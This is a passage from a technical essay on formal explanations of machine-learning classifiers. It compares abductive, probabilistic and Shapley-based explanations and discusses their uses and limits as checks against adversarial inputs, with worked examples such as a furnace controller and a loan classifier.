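| two or more 0s | class 1 (247 inputs) | class 0 (247 inputs) |

If we fix feature 9 at 1, 248 of the 256 matching inputs get class 1, or 96.9%. If we fix nothing, the share is 48.6%. So $\{9\}$ is a probabilistic explanation at $T = 95\%$. But the eight exceptions are the inputs that differ from the instance in exactly one of the first eight features, so changing any of those features alone changes the class. The only abductive explanation is $\{1,\dots,8\}$, which doesn't contain feature 9.

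This can happen because the count weights every input equally and very few inputs are close to the instance. With 20 free yes-or-no features, only 20 of the 1,048,576 combinations differ from the instance in a single feature. All 20 could be adversarial examples and the share would still be 99.998%.

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) weights inputs by how likely they are in the data instead of counting them equally. This suits someone who wants to understand the classifier's ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't help against an attacker, who can choose an input however rare it is.

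Part of the link survives. Removing a feature $j$ from a probabilistic explanation lowers the share below $T$. This new share is an average of the shares at each possible value of $j$. The share at the original value is at least $T$, so the share at some other value must be below $T$. For each feature in the explanation, there is therefore still an exception that changes that feature, though the exception may be far from the instance.

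### What the lower threshold buys

A lower threshold is useful because it allows shorter explanations. Izza and colleagues computed both kinds of explanation for random forests on 17 datasets and for binarised neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits.

| Data | Classifier | $T$ | Features in abductive explanation | Features in probabilistic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | random forest | 95% | 21.5 | 2.9 |
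| German credit | random forest | 95% | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| Adult income | random forest | 95% | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Parity | random forest | 95% | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Digits 1 and 8 | binarised network | 99% | 29.3 | 12.5 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | binarised network | 99% | 18.6 | 12.0 |

For the ionosphere data, a person can understand an explanation with three features much more easily than one with 21. There was almost nothing to gain on the parity data, where changing one bit can reverse the answer.

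The shorter explanations are harder to compute. An ordinary sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added, but here adding a feature can lower the share of inputs that keep the class. In the three-bit function from the earlier sections, which outputs 1 when ($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$ holds, fixing feature 3 at the instance $(1,0,0)$ keeps the class for three inputs out of four. Fixing features 1 and 3 keeps it for only one out of two. An algorithm that removes features one at a time can therefore stop at a set where it can't remove any single feature, even though it could remove several at once. Izza and colleagues accept such locally minimal sets. In earlier tests on decision trees, 99.8% of them were fully minimal, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) proves that for linear models they always are, provided the features vary independently.

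Each step also needs an estimate of the share. For the random forests, Izza and colleagues used random sampling, with a standard bound on the error. A single estimate needs 738 samples to be within 5 percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence, however many features there are. A set that passes at 95% may therefore have a true share of only 90%. For the networks, they used approximate model counting, in which a solver estimates how many inputs satisfy a set of constraints. This method took between 28 and 345 seconds per explanation on average, compared with about half a second for an abductive explanation.

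Their algorithm can start from an abductive explanation instead of the full set of features. In the nine-feature example, this would avoid the misleading $\{9\}$. If the algorithm starts from $\{1,\dots,8\}$, removing any feature lowers the share to 50%, so it would keep all eight.

### Testing LIME, Anchors and SHAP

Explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors come with weaker guarantees, or none. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva checked whether such explanations are sufficient sets. They trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, and explained the prediction for every distinct input. They then used a solver to look for an input that matched the explanation but got another class. LIME has to be told how many features to return, so they set that number to the size of a known abductive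 explanation. Ignatiev added results for SHAP in 2020. The table shows the share of explanations that were not sufficient.

| Dataset | Inputs | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| Compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

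When a set of features is not sufficient for a prediction, someone can change the prediction by altering only features outside the set. On the recidivism data, this was possible for nearly every anchor.

The anchors were mostly too short. On the German credit data, they averaged 2.2 features, while the abductive explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed by repairing or trimming them averaged 9.0. On the lending data, the only dataset on which the anchors did well, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4.

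Their small example is an animal classifier that labels a pit viper a reptile. The anchor is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also fits the anchor, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. The toad isn't a close neighbour of the pit viper, because the two differ in four features besides their names. However, the published model has much closer exceptions. If we give the pit viper feathers and change nothing else, the model classifies it as a bird, with a score of 0.285 for "bird" and an unchanged 0.029 for "reptile".

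The most obvious objection to these tests is that they assume every combination of feature values is possible, including a snake with feathers. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated the comparison with constraints extracted from the data. The share of sufficient explanations was then mostly above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. This is a large improvement, but it depends on the extracted constraints being true of new inputs.

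It is also a little unfair to hold Anchors to a guarantee that it never offered. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, asks only that the "precision" of an anchor, the share of matching inputs that keep the class, be high under some sampling distribution. The fairer test is whether the reported precision is right. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, made this test on binarised neural networks, with 300 inputs from each of three datasets. Anchors reported a precision of about 0.99 throughout. Ignatiev summarises what the counting gave:

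| Dataset | Counted precision, all inputs | Counted precision, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Lending | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Recidivism | 0.75 | 0.80 |

"Nearby" is generous here, since it covers every input that differs from the instance in at most half of the features outside the anchor.

With the settings used, the counting program guarantees its counts only to within a factor of 1.8, which is too loose to separate 0.67 from 0.99. Narodytska and colleagues rely on other studies in which the typical error was about 4%. Part of the gap may also come from the distribution, because Anchors normally samples according to the data, while the first column weights all inputs equally. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) also ran Anchors with uniform samples, and the explanations Anchors produced still fell short on both precision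 and length.

### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) repeated the sufficiency test on neural networks, with Anchors and another sampling method called SIS. At most 25% of the explanations from either method were sufficient.

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reran the original Anchors experiments on income, recidivism and lending data and looked for pairs of anchors that predict different classes but can both match the same input. It found such pairs for every dataset and model. By the 2019 theorem, the two anchors in such a pair can't both guarantee their classes. This check doesn't need a solver or access to the model's internals, but it can't identify which anchor is wrong.

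The 2026 papers add less. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares Anchors with abductive explanations for linear models that may decline to answer, but only on running time and explanation length. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out a more basic gap in LIME, which doesn't guarantee that the simpler model it fits agrees with the classifier even at the instance being explained.

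*Extending XReason* (2025) compared feature rankings on network-traffic data and found that the average rank correlation with a formal method was only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. The paper takes this as evidence that the formal method is more correct. By itself, a low correlation shows only that the methods disagree, and whether a ranking can be wrong depends on what it is meant to measure.

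### Features that no minimal change needs

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. By the hitting-set duality, an irrelevant feature is also in no contrastive explanation. So for any attack that changes an irrelevant feature, there is another attack that leaves that feature alone and changes only features the first one changed. In the nine-feature example, feature 9 is irrelevant. Setting features 1, 2 and 9 to 0 changes the class, but setting only feature 1 to 0 is enough.

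Whether a feature is relevant depends on the distance limit $\epsilon$. For the three-feature classifier from the section on nearby inputs, under $l_\infty$, features 2 and 3 are relevant when $\epsilon$ is between a third and 0.5 but irrelevant when it is between 0.5 and 1. Someone who ignores a feature because it is irrelevant at a large $\epsilon$ may overlook part of the smallest attack.

### The dispute over Shapley values

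Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. SHAP estimates them for the features of a prediction. Let $\phi(S)$ be the classifier's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on the features in $S$. With $m$ features in all, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Sv}(i) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big(\phi(S \cup \{i\}) - \phi(S)\big).$$

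If features are fixed one at a time in random order, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is fixed.

In 2023, a series of papers beginning with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* argued that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a compact example with four features, each 0 or 1. The class is 1 when feature 4 is 1 and exactly one of the first three features is 0. Otherwise the class is 0. The instance is $(1,1,1,1)$, which has class 0.

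Changing any of the first three features alone gives class 1. Changing feature 4 alone does not, and once the first three are fixed at 1, feature 4 makes no difference. The only abductive explanation is $\{1,2,3\}$, and feature 4 is irrelevant. Its Shapley value follows from four cases, which are equally likely in a random order:

| Already fixed among features 1 to 3 | Average output before fixing feature 4 | After | Shift |
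|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average shift is 11/64, or about 0.17, which is the irrelevant feature's Shapley value. The four Shapley values must add up to the output at the instance minus the overall average, which is $0 - 3/16$. The first three features are interchangeable, so each gets about $-0.12$. The irrelevant feature therefore ranks first by absolute value.

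*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the sets that the formula averages over. The paper argues that some sets of features shouldn't count in an explanation, even though any group of players may form a coalition in a game. In the table, feature 4's entire score comes from cases where the first three features are not all fixed.

One can reply that Shapley values measure something different, namely how much knowing a feature's value shifts the expected output, and that the result for feature 4 is correct by that measure. Class 1 is impossible if feature 4 is 0, so learning that it is 1 doubles the chance of class 1. The positive sign also indicates that the feature pushes the output away from the predicted class 0. This is useful for assessing robustness, because the three single-feature attacks work only while feature 4 is 1, and no single change alters the class at $(1,1,1,0)$.

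I find this reply convincing as a defence of the mathematics.

It is less convincing as a defence of how people read the scores, because a reader who guards the top-ranked feature would be guarding the only feature that no minimal attack needs to change.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also answers the objection that relevance depends on which abductive explanations one counts. A feature that is in no abductive explanation is also in none of the shortest ones, so feature 4 stays irrelevant even if one counts only the shortest.

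### Corrected scores

Formal feature attribution, which Izza and colleagues describe, scores a feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. A feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In Marques-Silva's other example, the instance is $(0,0,1,1)$ and the abductive explanations are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, so feature 2 scores 1, features 1 and 4 score 1/2, and feature 3 scores 0.

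| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value | Share of abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −0.125 | 1/2 |
| 2 | yes | −0.333 | 1 |
| 3 | no | 0.083 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 1/2 |

Feature 4 gets a Shapley value of 0 because fixing it raises the average output in some cases and lowers it by the same amount in others. Yet changing features 1 and 4 together changes the class, but changing either alone does not.

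*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* also mentions proposals to combine Shapley values with abductive explanations. One way is to replace $\phi(S)$ with 1 if $S$ is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. An irrelevant feature then scores 0, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. In the table's example, feature 2 would get 2/3, features 1 and 4 would get 1/6 each, and feature 3 would get 0.

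Computing exact scores of this kind requires finding every abductive explanation, and there may be exponentially many. For random forests on the German credit data, Izza and colleagues needed 156 seconds on average to find the features with non-zero scores, compared with 0.4 seconds to find one abductive explanation. All 21 features were relevant, so testing for relevance alone excluded none of them.

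A feature that appears in every abductive explanation (a score of 1) can change the class by itself, and no minimal attack uses a feature that appears in none (a score of 0). Scores in between don't determine how many features an attack must change. Features 1 and 4 in the table score 1/2, and changing those two is enough to alter the class. In the earlier rule that predicts class 1 when at least five of ten features are 1, every feature also scores 1/2 at the input of all 1s, but an attack there has to change six.

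## What an explanation can establish as a safety check

Suppose a reviewer has a verified explanation of one decision by a classifier and must decide whether to rely on that decision. The explanation consists of a set of features, a distance measure, an $\epsilon$, and a solver's proof that the set is sufficient within $\epsilon$. The reviewer can use this to work out which small changes to the input could alter the decision, but mostly cannot infer from it that the decision is sound.

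### Reading the result

What the reviewer may conclude depends on whether the set is empty and on how the program computed it.

| Result | Do attacks exist within $\epsilon$? | Does protecting the listed features block them all? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set, with proof | no | there is nothing to block |
| Non-empty set, every query answered | yes, at least one for each feature | yes |
| Non-empty set, some queries timed out | only certain if the solver found one | yes |
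| Set from an attack program that can miss adversarial examples | yes if the set is non-empty, otherwise unknown | not guaranteed |

An attack here is an adversarial example within $\epsilon$, and to protect a feature is to make sure that nobody can change its value.

Huang and Marques-Silva describe an $\epsilon$-AXp as an irreducible sufficient reason for the model not to have an adversarial example. The reason applies only while the listed features keep their values. If the list isn't empty, somebody who can change those values can change the decision, so the explanation doesn't establish that the model has no adversarial example.

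### Five sensors on a furnace

Suppose a controller shuts down a furnace when at least one of two temperature sensors (T1 and T2) and at least one of three pressure sensors (P1, P2 and P3) read above 80. T1 and T2 now read 74 and 77, and P1, P2 and P3 read 76, 71 and 72, so the furnace runs. A saboteur wants to force a shutdown and can shift every reading by up to 10 ($\epsilon = 10$ under $l_\infty$).

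All five readings are close enough to their limits for the saboteur to push them over. A shutdown requires one sensor of each type to exceed its limit, so there are six contrastive explanations, one for each pair of a temperature sensor and a pressure sensor. There are two abductive explanations, $\{T1, T2\}$ and $\{P1, P2, P3\}$. If the saboteur can't tamper with either temperature sensor, no temperature reading will exceed 80 and the furnace will keep running whatever the pressure readings are. Protecting all three pressure sensors also keeps it running.

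Protecting the sensors used in a known attack does not prevent other attacks. Suppose a test finds that raising T2 and P1 to 81 shuts the furnace down, and the operator shields those two sensors. The saboteur can still shut it down by raising T1 and P3 instead.

If every sensor costs the same to protect, the smallest explanation is the cheapest set that blocks every attack within $\epsilon$. This is because a set of protected sensors blocks all these attacks exactly when it is sufficient within $\epsilon$, and every sufficient set contains an abductive explanation. Here the smallest explanation is the two temperature sensors, so a reviewer who has only $\{P1, P2, P3\}$ would pay to protect one sensor more than necessary. If costs differ, the cheapest explanation may not be the smallest. For example, if shielding costs €5,000 per temperature sensor and €2,000 per pressure sensor, the three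 pressure sensors cost €6,000 to protect and the two temperature sensors cost €10,000. The weighted explanations of La Malfa and colleagues cover this case, with costs as the weights.

All of this applies to only one set of readings. Suppose the furnace later overheats, T1 reads 85, P1 reads 84 and the other three sensors read 70. The controller now predicts "shut down", and the only abductive explanation at $\epsilon = 10$ is $\{T1, P1\}$. If the operator shielded only the two temperature sensors because of the earlier explanation, a saboteur can keep the overheating furnace running by lowering P1's reading to 74. Shielding T1, T2 and P1 would cover both situations. But in another emergency the alarm may come from a different pair, and protecting every pair requires shielding all five sensors.

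### When the features look sensible

People often check an explanation by asking whether it is based on the right features. If a network classifies a road sign by the number printed on it, the decision seems trustworthy.

A road sign example in Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, shows the problem with this. The paper introduces VeriX+ and compares it with VeriX on a small network's decision about a 30 mph sign, with $\epsilon$ at 1% of the brightness range. The VeriX+ explanation has 117 pixels and centres on the number, while the VeriX explanation has 276 pixels, mostly scattered over the background. Wu and colleagues say the VeriX+ explanation makes more sense.

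The sensible explanation contains 117 pixels, so if the solver answered every query, there are at least 117 adversarial examples within 1% of this image, one for each pixel. A network can rely on the right part of a sign and still change its classification when those pixels change too slightly for anyone to notice.

The scattered explanation is also correct. Both sets of pixels guarantee the network's decision, and the tools found different sets because they tried the pixels in different orders. A reviewer who saw only the first set would conclude that the network relies on the number, while one who saw only the second would worry about the background. Together, the sets imply that every attack within 1% changes at least one pixel from each, though this may be a pixel they share.

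This can happen with only three features, as in an example from Boumazouza and colleagues where $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1\}$ are both minimal explanations of one classification. Similarly, suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income and low debts or who lives in a favoured postcode. For an applicant who qualifies both ways, $\{\text{income}, \text{debts}\}$ is an explanation and looks proper. It even proves that changing her postcode alone would not alter the decision. But $\{\text{postcode}\}$ is also an explanation, so the bank would approve a neighbour in the same postcode who had no income.

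A reviewer who suspects a group of features can fix only those features and check with one query whether they guarantee the class. For the applicant, fixing the postcode alone guarantees it. A negative answer is weaker evidence than a positive one, because those features may still matter in combination with others.

Even a complete list of sensible explanations wouldn't show that the decision is right, because wrong decisions have explanations too.

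### Choosing the distance

Huang and Marques-Silva say only that $\epsilon$ depends on the coverage the user wants from the explanation or on how robust the decision needs to be. The user therefore has to decide what kind of disturbance matters, and the original furnace readings show that this choice has large consequences.

| $\epsilon$ under $l_\infty$ | Sensors that can exceed 80 | Abductive explanations |
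|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | T2 at most | empty set |
| above 4, up to 6 | T2, P1 | {T2} and {P1} |
| above 6, up to 8 | T1, T2, P1 | {P1} and {T1,T2} |
| above 8, up to 9 | T1, T2, P1, P3 | {T1,T2} and {P1,P3} |
| above 9 | all five | {T1,T2} and {P1,P2,P3} |

If the only concern is measurement error and the sensors are accurate to within 3, the decision is safe as it stands. Against a saboteur who can shift readings by 7, protecting P1 is enough. If the saboteur can shift them by 8.5, protecting P1 is not enough, because raising T1 and P3 forces a shutdown. A set that is sufficient for a large $\epsilon$ is also sufficient for every smaller one, so it is safer to overestimate how far the saboteur can shift readings. If someone can replace a reading altogether, the reviewer should use no distance limit.

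The reviewer should also choose $\epsilon$ before computing anything. Unless the input lies on a decision boundary, some $\epsilon$ is small enough to make the input's explanation empty, so anyone who can adjust $\epsilon$ afterwards can get a certificate of robustness.

A single number can't describe every kind of disturbance. In the collision-avoidance networks, the same $\epsilon$ applies to an aircraft's position and to its speed, and its physical meaning depends on how the designers scaled the inputs. For images, Wu and colleagues used 5% of the brightness range for digits and 1% for road signs and photographs. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by much more than 1%, so their guarantees for signs don't cover such a change.

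A reviewer may also need a larger $\epsilon$ than any for which a proof is possible. Boumazouza and colleagues note that on tasks as complex as ImageNet, even networks trained for robustness may have provably safe regions that span only a few pixels.

### From tested inputs to the next one

If the reviewer draws 1,000 inputs at random from the classifier's normal work and all of them have empty explanations, then by a standard calculation the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such inputs lack robustness. The next input may still be one that does. The figure also assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the sample, which is no longer true when the camera gets a new lens or an attacker chooses the input.

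Adding more test inputs doesn't close the gap. Suppose a network has five inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1. The region within $l_\infty$ distance 0.05 of a point is a box with sides of at most 0.1, which fills at most one part in 100,000 of the space. Covering the space would therefore take at least 100,000 robust points. Huang and Marques-Silva tested three per network. For an image of 784 pixels, the minimum rises to $10^{784}$ points.

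To cover a new input, a proof must be computed for that input after it arrives and before anyone acts on it. VeriX+ took an average of 42 seconds to compute a full explanation for a digit and about four minutes for a road sign, in each case on the slower of two small networks. Such delays could be acceptable before a bank declines a loan, but four minutes is too long for a car to read a sign.

### Explanation size as an alarm

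Wu and colleagues also tried a less demanding use, treating the size of an explanation as a warning sign. If many small changes could overturn a decision, its explanation tends to need many fixed pixels, so a large explanation might indicate that the classifier is unreliable on that input.

The comparison is between two digit-classification networks with 20 hidden units each, one with ordinary training and the other also trained on adversarial examples. The "attacked" images below come from an attack on a third network. Each average covers 300 images but leaves out the robust ones, which have empty explanations.

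| Network | Images | Accuracy | Pixels, correct predictions | Pixels, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | original | 93.8% | 177 | 399 |
| Ordinary | attacked | 23.7% | 466 | 562 |
| Adversarially trained | original | 92.9% | 128 | 311 |
| Adversarially trained | attacked | 82.7% | 299 | 536 |

Explanations were larger for wrong predictions and for attacked images on both networks. The table understates the benefit of adversarial training, because 52% of the adversarially trained network's correct predictions on original images were robust, compared with 4% for the ordinary network. If we count the explanations for these robust predictions as size zero, the averages become 61 pixels for the adversarially trained network and 170 for the ordinary one.

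To test whether explanation size can help detect errors, Wu and colleagues took 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions for digits, and the same for road signs. They trained a simple classifier on 700 of each 1,000 predictions to detect errors from the size of the explanation and the network's confidence. On the remaining 300, it was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for signs, where guessing would give about 50%. Size alone did about as well as confidence, which takes no extra computation.

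In normal use, far fewer than half of predictions are wrong. The ordinary digit network misclassifies about 62 of every 1,000 images. A detector that is right 82% of the time on both correct and wrong predictions would flag 51 of those 62 errors, but it would also flag 169 correct predictions, so fewer than a quarter of the predictions it flagged would be wrong.

Explanation size worked better for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The researchers gave a digit network photographs and road signs, cropped and converted to grey. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 93% of the time, and a randomly chosen road sign did about 98% of the time. Confidence was worse at separating both kinds of image from digits. The test was easy, though, because a photograph of a lorry looks nothing like a handwritten digit, and letters would have been harder to distinguish.

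The size of an explanation depends on the order in which the program tries the pixels, which limits the use of size as an alarm. For one road-sign network, changing the order reduced the average size from 529 pixels to 334 on the same images. An alarm threshold therefore only makes sense for one ordering.

More seriously, a wrong prediction can be locally robust and so have an empty explanation. This happened with 6 of the 300 wrong predictions that the adversarially trained network made on original images. An alarm based on explanation size would rank these predictions as the safest. An attacker who knows about the alarm could aim for such inputs, but the experiment did not test such an attack.

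### Alarms based on attributions

Older proposals looked at which features an explanation highlights instead of how many. Ignatiev and colleagues cite two from 2018, by Liu and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, that use interpretations of a model to detect adversarial inputs. The method of Tao and colleagues, mentioned in the background section, looks for neurons that respond to attributes a person can perceive.

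Detectors of this kind rely on attacked inputs having unusual explanations. Later work undermined that assumption for attribution methods, which score each feature's importance. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, review attacks that change a model's prediction without changing the attribution. This doesn't show how either 2018 detector would perform, but it means that a normal-looking attribution is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the input.

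If a verified explanation holds within $\epsilon$ and the prediction changes within that distance, at least one listed feature must have changed value. However, the new input may have an explanation that lists the same features with different values. For example, a controller that checks only whether a temperature exceeds 80 gives different outputs at 79 and 81, but the explanation is $\{\text{temperature}\}$ in both cases. A reviewer who sees the listed features without their values would see no difference between the two explanations.

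### Controllers that act over several steps

So far each decision has stood alone. A robot's controller makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the input to the next. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* extends abductive explanations to this case. A run consists of states $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and the actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ that the network $N$ chose in them. A transition relation $T$ specifies which state can follow which, given the action. An explanation is a list of feature sets $E_1, \dots, E_k$, one for each step, such that every run $x_1, \dots, x_k$ that $T$ allows satisfies

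$$\big(x_{i,j} = s_{i,j} \text{ for every step } i \text{ and every } j \in E_i\big) \rightarrow \big(N(x_i) = a_i \text{ for every step } i\big).$$

In words: in every possible run that has these values at these steps, the network takes the same actions.

The transition relation can make explanations much shorter. In the paper's example, a network has three inputs, and the third never changes between steps. Fixing the third input at either step guarantees the action at that step. Explaining the two steps separately gives $(\{3\}, \{3\})$, but fixing the input at the first step also fixes it at the second, so $(\{3\}, \emptyset)$ is enough.

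Such an explanation can be computed by chaining $k$ copies of the network into one large network, but this is slow. The incremental method goes through the run one step at a time and keeps every feature of the later steps fixed. At step $i$, the features already chosen guarantee the earlier actions, and the fully fixed states guarantee the later ones. Only $a_i$ can change, so each query needs only one copy of the network.

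The paper's method finds a smallest explanation by working backwards. It takes a change that could alter the action at one step and checks whether earlier steps could lead to it. Some changes are possible by themselves, some require earlier changes too, and some can't occur in any run. The method collects the minimal sets of changes that can occur, then computes a smallest set that contains at least one element from each.

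The researchers tested these methods on GridWorld, in which an agent crosses a grid with obstacles. They used a network with eight inputs and four possible actions, and 931 runs of up to 14 steps.

| Method | Goal | Average time | Average size | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained copies | minimal | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Separate steps | minimal at each step | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| Incremental | minimal | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
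| Chained copies | smallest | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Backwards | smallest | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

Each size is the total number of features across all steps, averaged over the runs that the method solved. The averages of 14 and 7 are hard to reconcile, since both methods should return an explanation of the smallest possible size and the backwards method solved nearly every run. The results were similar for TurtleBot, a robot with nine inputs.

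In one run of eight steps, the network received 64 readings, and five were enough to guarantee the whole path. Most of those five were location readings at the start, and one was a sensor reading at the sixth step.

Protecting those five readings keeps the agent on its path despite differences in its surroundings, such as other obstacles, but not against every attack. The proof assumes that each state follows from the one before, so if the agent moves right, its next location reading must reflect the move. A saboteur who feeds it a false location at step 4 violates that assumption, and the guarantee no longer applies.

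The explanations of separate steps are more useful for protecting against tampering, although the paper treats their size as a drawback. They don't rely on the transition relation, so they hold even if the readings at different steps contradict each other. They require about 34 fixed readings on average instead of 7, according to the table.

Neither kind of explanation shows that the path was good. Even if the agent drives into a wall, some set of readings guarantees that it will, and that set is a valid explanation.

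### What attackers can learn from explanations

Publishing explanations might help attackers if the explanations identify the features that attacks must change. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* raises this concern but, following Wachter and colleagues, also says that counterfactual explanations help people understand a decision, decide what to do next and contest the result. Wachter and colleagues argued that such explanations also satisfy the "right to explanation" for fully automated decisions in Recital 71 of the European Union's data protection regulation.

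How much an attacker learns depends on what the operator publishes. A single abductive explanation doesn't reveal which changes would flip the decision, as the restaurant example showed. A contrastive explanation with its witness is much more useful to an attacker, because the witness is an input that changes the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues showed that a complete list of abductive explanations for a class is enough to derive the closest adversarial example.

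A bank that gives each applicant one explanation may therefore reveal more than it intended. Applicants can compare their letters and build a list of explanations that gets closer to complete as it grows. They couldn't be sure the list was complete, so an attack derived from it might fail, but they may lose little by trying a false application.

Still, the bank usually wants applicants to act on what they learn. If a letter says that a higher salary would have changed the decision, and the applicant gets a better-paid job, that isn't an attack. The trouble comes from features the bank doesn't verify, such as the number of pets in the earlier loan example. Keeping explanations secret wouldn't remove that weakness, and people could still find it by trial and error. The bank would do better to verify such features or stop using them, and its staff can find them by reading the explanations before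 applicants see them.

The argument for disclosure is weaker when nobody outside the organization has a decision to contest. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* describes a hypothetical postal service that reads handwritten digits by machine and pays the sender €5 for every letter that goes to the wrong address. Its engineers can use changed images to find where the classifier fails, but a sender who had the same images could copy them onto envelopes and collect the money. Senders don't need the images to get their letters delivered, so the postal service loses nothing by keeping the images private until its engineers have used them to repair the classifier.
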